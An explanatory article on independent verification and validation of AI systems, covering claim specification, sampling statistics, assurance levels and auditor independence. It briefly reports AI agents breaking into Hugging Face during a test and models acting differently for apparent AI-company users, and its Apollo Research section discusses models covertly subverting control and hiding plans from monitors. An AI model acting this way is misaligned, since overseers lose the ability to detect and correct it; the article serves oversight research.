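# Independent verification and validation of AI models and datasets

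## What independent verification and validation means for AI

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the practice of having people outside a development team check what the team has built. Engineers developed it for software whose failure could kill someone or lose a spacecraft. In AI, an independent person or organization, called the assessor, checks the claims that a developer (the company that built a model or assembled a dataset) makes about its models, training data and safety measures. The developer can inspect its own files, but customers and regulators can mostly just type prompts into the model and read a published report, so without an assessor they have to take the developer's word.

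Suppose an insurance company wants to use a language model for its customer help line. The developer promises that the model's training data contain no medical records and that the model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions on making poison. The insurer cannot see the data. It can test the model with dangerous requests, but a few dozen refusals would be little evidence of how the model handles requests the insurer did not think to try.

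### Two different questions

Verification means checking that a stated claim or specification is true of the model, dataset or process. Validation means checking that the model, dataset or process, or the test used on it, is fit for the purpose people rely on it for. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a 1993 chapter on software for the Space Shuttle, derives "verification" from the Latin for truth and "validation" from the Latin for being worth something.

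Verification requires a specification to compare the system with, while validation requires knowledge of who will use it and for what, according to NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer can therefore have the model verified without meeting the insurer, but nobody can validate it for the help line without asking the insurer what the help line is for.

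For the claim about medical records, the developer may have defined a medical record as a file exported from a hospital's record system and screened its data for such files. An assessor repeats the screening, finds none, and the claim passes verification. But the same data may hold forum posts in which people pasted their test results, or court filings with a doctor's letter attached. The insurer wanted assurance that the model would never repeat a stranger's diagnosis to a customer, and the claim doesn't provide it. If the assessor instead finds two hundred hospital files, all describing invented patients from a teaching collection, the claim is false as stated, but those files don't reveal any real person's diagnosis.

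The claim about refusals can also pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the developer reports that the model refused 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the assessor verifies the number by rerunning the list and getting 99% again. If every request on the list was in plain English and the insurer's customers write in four languages, the test was the wrong one for this buyer, and validation fails before anyone considers the model itself.

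Software engineers often treat verification and validation as one activity, as the National Academies chapter describes. The distinction is worth making for AI because developers tend to publish verified numbers that buyers tend to read as validated.

### Where the practice comes from

NASA founded its IV&V program in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and from the presidential commission on the loss of the shuttle Challenger. The program is based in Fairmont, West Virginia. It covers only the software projects that the agency's chief engineer selects each year as those where failure is most likely and would do the most harm, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program*.

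The engineering profession had a written standard by then. IEEE (1986), the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, approved standard 1012 on plans for software verification and validation, and the US government adopted it for federal use. The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published as 1012-2024, covers whole systems and hardware too. It sets requirements by "integrity level", so that a system whose failure would do more damage gets more checking. (The AI Assurance Levels that some researchers now propose grade something else, the confidence that a check of an AI system can support.)

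Independence in this tradition has three parts, and the National Academies chapter spells them out.

- Technical independence: the checkers did not build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem without the builders' influence. They use their own tools, or separately test any tool they have to share, so that a flaw in the tool cannot hide a flaw in the software.
- Managerial independence: the checkers sit in a different organization and decide for themselves what to examine, how, when, and which problems to pursue.
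- Financial independence: somebody outside the development organization controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can stop an awkward inquiry by moving the money.

The US Navy met all three kinds of independence on its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write software and a separate one check it. Most arrangements fall short on at least one. On the Shuttle, the outside checking contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the contractors writing the code, which the chapter counts as a modified form of independence. In the insurer's case, the assessor loses technical independence if it only reruns the developer's own list of requests, and managerial independence if the developer decides which of the developer's claims it may examine.

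However, the Air Force told the National Academies committee that the farther its checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) calls the opposite mistake, a lack of independence, "a recipe for failure" in its subtitle.

Bank supervisors adopted a similar rule. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. They wanted people with no stake in a model's approval to validate it. Validation had three main parts: examining whether the model's design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. A bank that buys a model from a vendor who will not show the code is in a position close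 to the insurer's. Under the guidance, the bank still had to validate the model, relying more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs moved and on comparing the model with others.

### What carries over, and what does not

The rules about independence apply to AI almost unchanged because they concern people and money. The practice of spending the most effort where failure would do the most harm also carries over. The first difficulty is with the specification.

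A team writing flight software begins with a list of requirements, and a checker can trace each one through the code to a test. A language model's behavior instead comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit its examples. "Refuses dangerous requests" is too imprecise to serve as such a requirement, because no one can list every dangerous request and people disagree about the borderline ones. NIST's outline says that some objectives resist being turned into testable criteria at all. It adds that engineers usually manage complexity by testing the parts and then how they fit together, but that this works badly for AI models because their behavior is hard to predict from the parts.

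The documents make it look more settled than it is how far mathematics can help. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, rather than testing it on samples. NIST's outline says that this is not generally achievable for large models. ISO/IEC (2025), the joint committee of the two main international standards bodies, nonetheless gives formal methods a long chapter in its draft 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems. The two positions are probably compatible. It is feasible to prove a narrow property of a small network, such as that tiny changes to an image never change its label. But proving that a large language model never helps a poisoner would require a mathematical definition of helping a poisoner, which nobody has. For claims like the insurer's, the assessor has to rely on evidence from samples and report the findings as likelihoods.

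The second difference is that the system under test keeps changing. The ISO/IEC draft lists software updates, improved algorithms and new data among the changes that can alter the conditions of a check after deployment. The system's surroundings also change, so its inputs drift away from the data it learned from. NIST's outline therefore treats evaluation results as time-bound. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a security model in which operators keep monitoring and updating an AI system. For the insurer, this means a refusal rate measured in March may not hold for later versions of the model.

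Banking rules are a closer precedent because banks have dealt with both difficulties for years. Their models are also built from data and also become outdated. But a bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted and can compare its model's prediction with that outcome. When an AI model gives someone dangerous instructions, often nobody reports it, so there may be no later outcome to compare with.

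An assessor often has to collect facts from both the developer and the end user. According to NIST's outline, the developer understands its model deeply but may not know how resellers and end users use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight.

### The standards are still drafts

Assessors have few finished standards made for AI to cite. The main one is ISO/IEC 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), an overview of testing AI systems published in November 2025. It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on the system's risks.

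National bodies voted on Part 3, which covers verification and validation, between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second draft for formal approval in February, and that draft was still the latest version on sale in August. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The German standards body, DIN, still listed it as a work item in August on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Part 8, on systems that generate text from prompts, was under development at ISO/IEC in June, with a working-group draft.

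NIST is no further along. Its early proposals, which it calls "zero drafts", give the standards bodies a starting point. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as an outline, although a companion on public documentation of models and datasets had reached a full draft. In August, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organizations can use to design assessments around their own goals. It asked commenters first about the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. On November 24, NIST requested public comment on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). For now, anyone shown a certificate saying that a model "meets the standard for AI verification" should ask which draft it refers to.

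### Five things an assessor can check

Each claim about an AI system concerns one of five objects, and much confusion comes from checking one object and drawing conclusions about another.

- The dataset is the collection of text, images or other material that the developer trained on. "No medical records" is a claim about this.
- The training run is the long computation that turned the data into a model. A developer might claim that it used the declared dataset and nothing else.
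- The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, often many billions of them. Together with the program that runs them they are the model. Developers save copies as training proceeds, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.
- The deployed service is what the customer reaches: some checkpoint, plus the filters, hidden instructions and other software around it.
- The reported results are the scores and findings that the developer publishes.

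A clean dataset reassures the insurer only if the training run used it and produced the weights now on sale. Test scores matter only if they came from those weights inside the same surrounding software. The refusals may come from a separate filter that catches dangerous requests before the model reads them. In that case, an assessor who tests the weights alone and one who tests the whole service will correctly report different numbers.

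### Access, fingerprints and error rates

What an assessor can establish depends on how much access the developer gives. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which can show that a harmful answer was almost as likely as the refusal the model gave. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. Diakopoulos (2026) gives an example of its value in *Auditing AI Behavior*, where an auditor with the weights can train the model a little further to see whether its safety training survives.

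Even full white-box access does not include the training data. Diakopoulos classes access to the data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, and the insurer's first claim belongs in that category. Developers guard weights and data closely, and techniques such as secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to allow checks without exposing either.

Several checks depend on showing that a file has not changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of its dataset in January and show the dataset to an assessor in June. The assessor recomputes the hash, and a match means that nobody has altered the file in between.

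A commitment is a fingerprint that a developer publishes in advance to fix a file without revealing it. If outsiders could guess the contents, they could hash their guesses and compare the results with the published fingerprint, so the developer mixes in a secret random number. It publishes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the file, *r* the random number and *H* the hash function, and discloses *r* and *m* only to the assessor. A commitment does not ensure that the file is accurate or complete. For example, the developer may have removed the embarrassing parts of a dataset before committing to it.

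Most tests make mistakes, and two rates describe how often. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a test catches, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a screening tool for medical records has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and is run on a million documents, of which 100 are real records. It finds 95 of them and misses five. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 documents, or 9,999, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is a real record. An assessor who reported "10,094 suspected medical records" would badly mislead an insurer, and so would a developer who quoted only the 95%.

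Evaluating refusals also requires both numbers, because a model that refuses every request catches all the dangerous ones but is useless on a help line.

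## Turning a claim into something that can be checked

Developers often word their claims so loosely that no evidence could contradict them. "Our model is safe" doesn't specify which model, which dangers or how many mistakes are too many. More careful wording can be almost as vague. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A reader who doesn't know the tests can't tell what improved. The assessor therefore starts by agreeing with the developer on a claim that a test could prove false.

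### Filling in the blanks

A checkable claim specifies an object, a version, a population of cases, a threshold, a date and the evidence that would count as failure. The table shows two common promises rewritten this way. The first is about the insurance company's help line.

| Part of the claim | "Our model is safe" | "Our data are licensed" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The help-line service, including its filters and hidden instructions | The text dataset behind the model |
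| Version | Release 4.2, as sold to the insurer | The files whose hash the developer published in January |
| Population of cases | Requests for help in poisoning someone, in the customers' four languages | Every document in those files |
| Threshold | Harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 without a license |
| Date | Tests run from March 1 to 12 | Licenses in force on the day training began |
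| Evidence of failure | An answer that two of three toxicologists think would help a poisoner | A document for which the developer cannot produce a license covering AI training |

People tend to skip the last row, and this causes the worst arguments. Once an embarrassing answer turns up, the developer has a reason to call it harmless, and the assessor can no longer settle the definition without seeming to take sides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the most advanced developers, recommends that assessors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Scientists call this pre-registration.

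A claim should specify the model version because it can be true of release 4.2 while an earlier checkpoint is causing problems inside the company. Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

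The two sides also have to agree on what counts as one case. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). If the insurer's model only answers questions, a case is one question and its answer. If it can also open customer files and send emails, a case is a whole task, and the harmful step could come anywhere in it.

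### Existence, rates and absence

The claim "our data are licensed" could mean that the developer has signed some licenses, that licenses cover nearly all the documents, or that the dataset contains no unlicensed documents. The first is a claim about existence, the second about a rate and the third about an absence, and they need very different evidence.

An existence claim is the easiest to check, because one confirmed instance proves it. For example, if a developer claims to have a contract with a newspaper, it can show the assessor the signed contract, and the assessor can ask the newspaper to confirm that it is genuine.

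Checking a claim about a rate requires a random sample. If the assessor draws about 3,000 documents at random and finds a valid license for every one, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 documents lack a license. In a dataset of a billion documents, almost a million could still be unlicensed.

Absence claims are the hardest to check, because a single counterexample refutes them and no sample can establish them. The assessor would have to examine every document with a method that misses nothing, and know that the developer had handed over every document. Suppose the screening tool from the earlier example, which catches 95% of medical records, scans the whole dataset and flags nothing. If the dataset held one medical record, the tool had a 1 in 20 chance of missing it. If it held five, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 3 million, provided each miss were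 independent of the others. But misses are rarely independent. For example, a tool that cannot read scanned handwriting will miss every handwritten letter, whether the dataset holds one or five thousand.

Assessors can sometimes replace a claim that something does not exist with a narrower one that they can check. They set a minimum size and then account for everywhere that something larger could exist. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an assessor who confirms that a company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Large training runs use a great deal of computing power, so the assessor can support this conclusion by accounting for all of the company's computing power. This would not rule out smaller undisclosed runs.

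### A worked example: fewer than 1 in 1,000

Suppose the insurer and the developer agree on the claim in the first column of the table. The assessor needs to know how many requests to send.

Call the true rate of harmful answers *p*. The chance that one request gets a harmless answer is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent requests all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The claim is false if *p* is 1 in 1,000 or more. In the borderline case, where *p* is exactly 0.001, a clean run of *n* requests has probability 0.999ⁿ. The assessor wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a model that breaks the claim would rarely pass by luck:

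0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The assessor must send 2,995 requests and get no harmful answers. The number of requests needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold. A threshold of 1 in 100 needs only 299 requests, while 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956. The few dozen refusals the insurer could collect on its own were weak evidence for the same reason. Fifty refusals in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

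"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how believable the claim was before the test.

The calculation assumes that the toxicologists notice every harmful answer. The assessor can test this by mixing some known harmful answers in with the answers they review. If the toxicologists catch 90% of them, a model at the threshold would produce a detected failure only 0.9 times per 1,000 requests, and the assessor needs 3,328 requests instead.

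One harmful answer fails the test, but the claim may still be true. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 meets the claim, yet it would get through 2,995 requests without a harmful answer only about 22% of the time. The developer may therefore ask for a larger test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,740 requests at the same confidence. That is reasonable if the developer and assessor agree on it in advance. If the assessor runs the small test first and extends it only when a failure appears, a model at the threshold gets two chances, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

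The requests must also be independent. If the assessor writes thirty requests and has a program reword each one a hundred times, it has 3,000 prompts but may learn little more from them than from the original thirty.

The result holds only for the kind of request in the sample. Suppose the assessor splits its 3,328 requests evenly among the four languages and sees no harmful answers. The claim passes for the four languages together, but the assessor has only 832 requests in each language, enough to rule out a harmful-answer rate above about 1 in 250. If the insurer wants the 1 in 1,000 promise to hold in each language, the assessor has to send 3,328 requests in each.

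The sample also provides little information about a determined attacker, who doesn't pick requests at random. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who kept rewording the request would have an even chance of succeeding within about 700 attempts, and a clever attacker would need fewer. The model may also respond differently to the assessor than to a customer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Small differences matter when the threshold is 1 in 1,000, so the assessor should send its requests through ordinary customer accounts if it can.

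### Four levels of assurance

The calculation measures only sampling uncertainty. It doesn't account for the possibility that the developer gave the assessor a specially prepared version of the service. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a conclusion depends on trusting the developer.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What the assessor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
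|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system; black-box access to several versions, plus word probabilities and the model's written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements, including that its staff do what its documents describe | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems, parts of the training data, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | That the parts it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
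| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one assessor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

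The poison test can be run at AAL-1 because it needs only a way to send requests and a panel to grade the answers. However, an AAL-1 assessor has to accept the developer's assurance that the tested service is the one customers use. An AAL-2 assessor checks this itself and also reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests, which can reveal whether the developer published only favorable results.

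The promise that the training data contains no medical records is harder to match to an assurance level. An AAL-2 assessor sees only subsets of the data, so it can estimate how common medical records are but cannot confirm that there are none. At AAL-3, the assessor gets access to all the training data. Assessments at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but Brundage and colleagues warn that they are less likely to detect fraud.

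The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It estimated that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily and soon. The dates and costs are loose guesses, and several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would carry out such assessments. The column on trust is more useful than the dates or costs, because a buyer can read it as a list of ways a favorable report could still be wrong.

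### Apollo Research's claim-based design

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has built an assessment around claims of this kind. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that embedded assessors, who work inside the developer for a period, try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. The assessment covers scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend.

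Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues to build frontier models. The claims concern subversion, which here means a model undermining the methods that align and control it or its successors.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
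3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment, meaning use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Because Apollo wrote the list of claims, a developer cannot offer only those it expects to pass. The claims also cover evidence from different stages of a model's lifecycle, so passing the final tests cannot hide a problem in training.

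The claim "never attempted" depends on the claim about detection. Suppose the developer's monitors catch half of all attempts and have raised no alarm. If the model had made five attempts, the chance of missing them all would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the lack of alarms is decent evidence against five attempts but poor evidence against one. This calculation also assumes that each miss is independent, but a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning might evade the monitors every time. An assessor can plant fake attempts to measure how many the monitors catch, but nobody knows how closely the fakes resemble real attempts.

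In November, Apollo began to put the design into practice at OpenAI. Six of its staff will work within the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's description of the work, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), words two of the claims differently. Apollo had written that strong tests "suggest" no propensity for subversion, whereas OpenAI writes that strong tests do not elicit it. OpenAI's version is easier to check, because it describes what happened in the tests, but it promises less about how the model will behave elsewhere. Apollo had also written that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas OpenAI writes that it would be "detectable", a word Apollo also uses in its own announcement. Detectable reasoning could still go undetected if the monitors were switched off. An assessor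 should hold the developer to the original wording, because that is the wording that protects people.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavorable. The pilot has produced no findings yet.

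### What the written conclusion must contain

A precise claim is of little use if the report on it is vague. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, offers a template and checklist for the background readers need, which developers can add to the reports they already publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks for enough detail about the context of use that readers can judge how broadly the results apply. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its assurance level and any reservations, and to explain the reasoning fully enough that another assessor with the same access could repeat the key steps.

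For the help line, a conclusion that met these demands might read as follows.

- **Scope:** Release 4.2 of the help-line service, tested March 1–12 with requests for help in poisoning someone, in four languages.
- **Exclusions:** All other dangers, attackers who try repeatedly, the developer's other products, and the training data. The insurer did not ask about the first three. The developer refused access to the data.
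- **Evidence:** 3,328 requests and no answer that the panel judged harmful. The panel caught 90% of the harmful answers that the assessor planted.
- **Confidence:** 95% that the service gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests overall, and to fewer than about 1 in 250 in any one language. This is an AAL-1 conclusion. The assessor took the developer's word that it tested the service on sale.
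- **Expiry:** June 12.
- **Changes that void it:** A new checkpoint, any change to the filters or hidden instructions, a new tool for the model to use, or a fifth language.

The report should give the reason for each exclusion, because a refusal of access means something different from a lack of interest. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the assessor draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

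The expiry date is partly a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly such conclusions go out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and three months is a sensible upper limit for the help line too. The list of changes that void the conclusion matters more, because the developer could replace the filter the day after the test. Brundage and colleagues note that modest changes, such as relaxing a filter's threshold or sending some users to a different model, can alter the risk substantially. They also acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A strict list like this one will force some unnecessary retesting, but that seems better than missing a dangerous failure, since the test is cheap.

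### When a narrow report passes for a broad one

Even when an assessor confirms a precise claim, the developer can still advertise it as a broader one. An assessor might confirm only a claim about poison in four languages, and the developer could then describe the model as "independently tested for safety". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may read a favorable report as approval of the whole system, even if the assessor never examined some of its major risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the concern does not depend on that. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about companies with many models, where a report can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company.

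Nobody can test a claim as broad as "the model is safe", so a broad assessment has to consist of many narrow claims. Even if all of them are true, they may not show that the model is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. At least one of the claims therefore has to cover the whole service under realistic conditions.

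Listing the exclusions helps a careful buyer but does little for a customer who sees only the advertisement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the assessor should attest that it is fair. They also want assessors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Both measures address the main weakness, that a developer can choose both what is assessed and how the result is presented to the public.

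The insurer can protect itself more simply by listing the dangers before the developer proposes a test. If the insurer lists eight and the assessor examines one, the report should show all eight, with the other seven marked "not assessed".

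## Choosing an assessor who is independent

A list of dangers protects the insurer only if the assessor reports honestly on each one. The developer usually picks and pays the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors that developers select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test some models, but it fits the insurer's case.

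### How a conflict of interest bends a finding

Publishing only the best of several reports can mislead the insurer even if every assessor is honest. In the poison test, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer hires five assessors in confidence to test such a model, and each runs the test properly, the chance that at least one reports a pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The insurer should therefore ask in writing how many assessors the developer hired for this release and what happened to their reports.

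A developer can also choose an assessor by reputation, before any test begins. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that when clients pick their own auditors, an auditor gains business by becoming known as lenient. Auditors also need a reputation for honesty, which is the usual counterargument. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. But the collapse came too late for Enron's investors, and a lenient firm may do good business for years before a failure exposes it.

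Payment most obviously biases an assessor when the fee depends on the result. A flat fee can also distort the findings if it is too small to cover the work, because the assessor then has to skip some of it. The hope of repeat business adds pressure even if the developer never mentions it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

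An assessor that owns part of the developer loses money when it publishes bad news. Shared staff create a less obvious conflict. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. An employee of the assessor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a similar problem. These conflicts can bias even an assessor who acts in good faith. Duflo and colleagues cite some psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial.

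The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, sets rules that address these worries. Under these rules, frontier developers should not own or govern an assessor or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The assessor keeps editorial control, discloses its remaining conflicts, and has funding that will continue after an unflattering report. The rules are sensible, although several signatories run organizations that assess AI and might benefit from excluding large consulting firms.

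### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on these pressures comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants around two large cities for the change.

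| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured 20% of the readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, higher pay for auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' |

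The fee mattered because a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and at the ordinary price many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The colleges usually took the second measurements, called backchecks, at the same spot in the plant within a couple of weeks of the audit. They never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

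To set the incentive pay, the researchers scaled the gaps between each auditor's readings and the backchecks so that different pollutants were comparable, then averaged them. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules changed the auditors' behavior rather than merely attracting more honest firms.

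A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The experiment cannot show which change produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. They offer some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business even with backchecks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

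The ordinary system already had, on paper, the safeguards that people often propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet with little oversight in practice and plants choosing and paying their auditors, 29% of readings were still false.

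### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Whether they apply to AI depends first on whether anyone can repeat the measurement. A refusal test is in some ways easier to backcheck than a chimney reading, because emissions vary from day to day while a saved checkpoint doesn't change. A second assessor could resend a fifth of the poison requests and compare the answers.

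Apollo's claim that a model has no propensity for subversion is much harder to backcheck, because two competent assessors may disagree about the same model. Paying them according to how closely they agree would penalize an assessor who noticed something the other missed. Accuracy bonuses should therefore apply only to things another assessor can check, such as counts, scores and whether the first assessor ran the tests it reported.

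Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the sample, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and fewer still have the toxicologists for a poisoning test. If four firms qualify, but one sells the developer other services and another is fully booked, only two remain to choose from, and the developer could cultivate relationships with both.

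The shortage of clients may matter even more. A Gujarati auditor who lost one plant had hundreds of others to approach, but an assessor of frontier models has perhaps a dozen possible customers, so offending even one is a serious risk. Paying assessors from a central pool is therefore probably more urgent in AI than assigning them at random. Adequate pay would also help bring new firms into the field.

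The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it often acted. The researchers matched its inspections to 4,269 warnings, penalties and other actions. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected truthful reports to reach a regulator with those powers. An AI developer whose bad report goes only to its own board has less reason to change anything.

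A buyer can compare the assessor's fee with the cost of the work without needing a new institution. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited level of assurance costs $300,000 or more, so if a report at that level costs $20,000, the insurer should ask which tests the assessor left out.

### Accreditation, registers and a clearinghouse

Accreditation means an outside body checks the assessors' competence and impartiality. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills individual practitioners need, as first steps toward professional certification. It leaves the accreditation of whole firms until later because the standards are not yet mature.

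Several groups are trying to fill that gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets terms for independent assessments and has some early users. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document on third-party evaluators.

American states are taking up the idea of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers under state rules. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them, describes two California measures enacted in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for IVOs. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider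 in early 2027.

A register can keep out incompetent firms, and the state can remove dishonest ones from it. But the developer can still choose among the registered firms, and the example of Gujarat's certified auditors shows that certification alone may achieve little.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo goes further, proposing that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. It recommends private auditors under federal oversight rather than a government testing agency, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

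Of the current proposals, this one comes closest to the Gujarat design, because it changes both who chooses the assessor and who pays them. The same fees could fund backchecks. Its weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so the developers that expect the worst reports have the strongest reason to stay out. The clearinghouse would also become the obvious target for lobbying, since whoever influenced its assignments would influence every audit.

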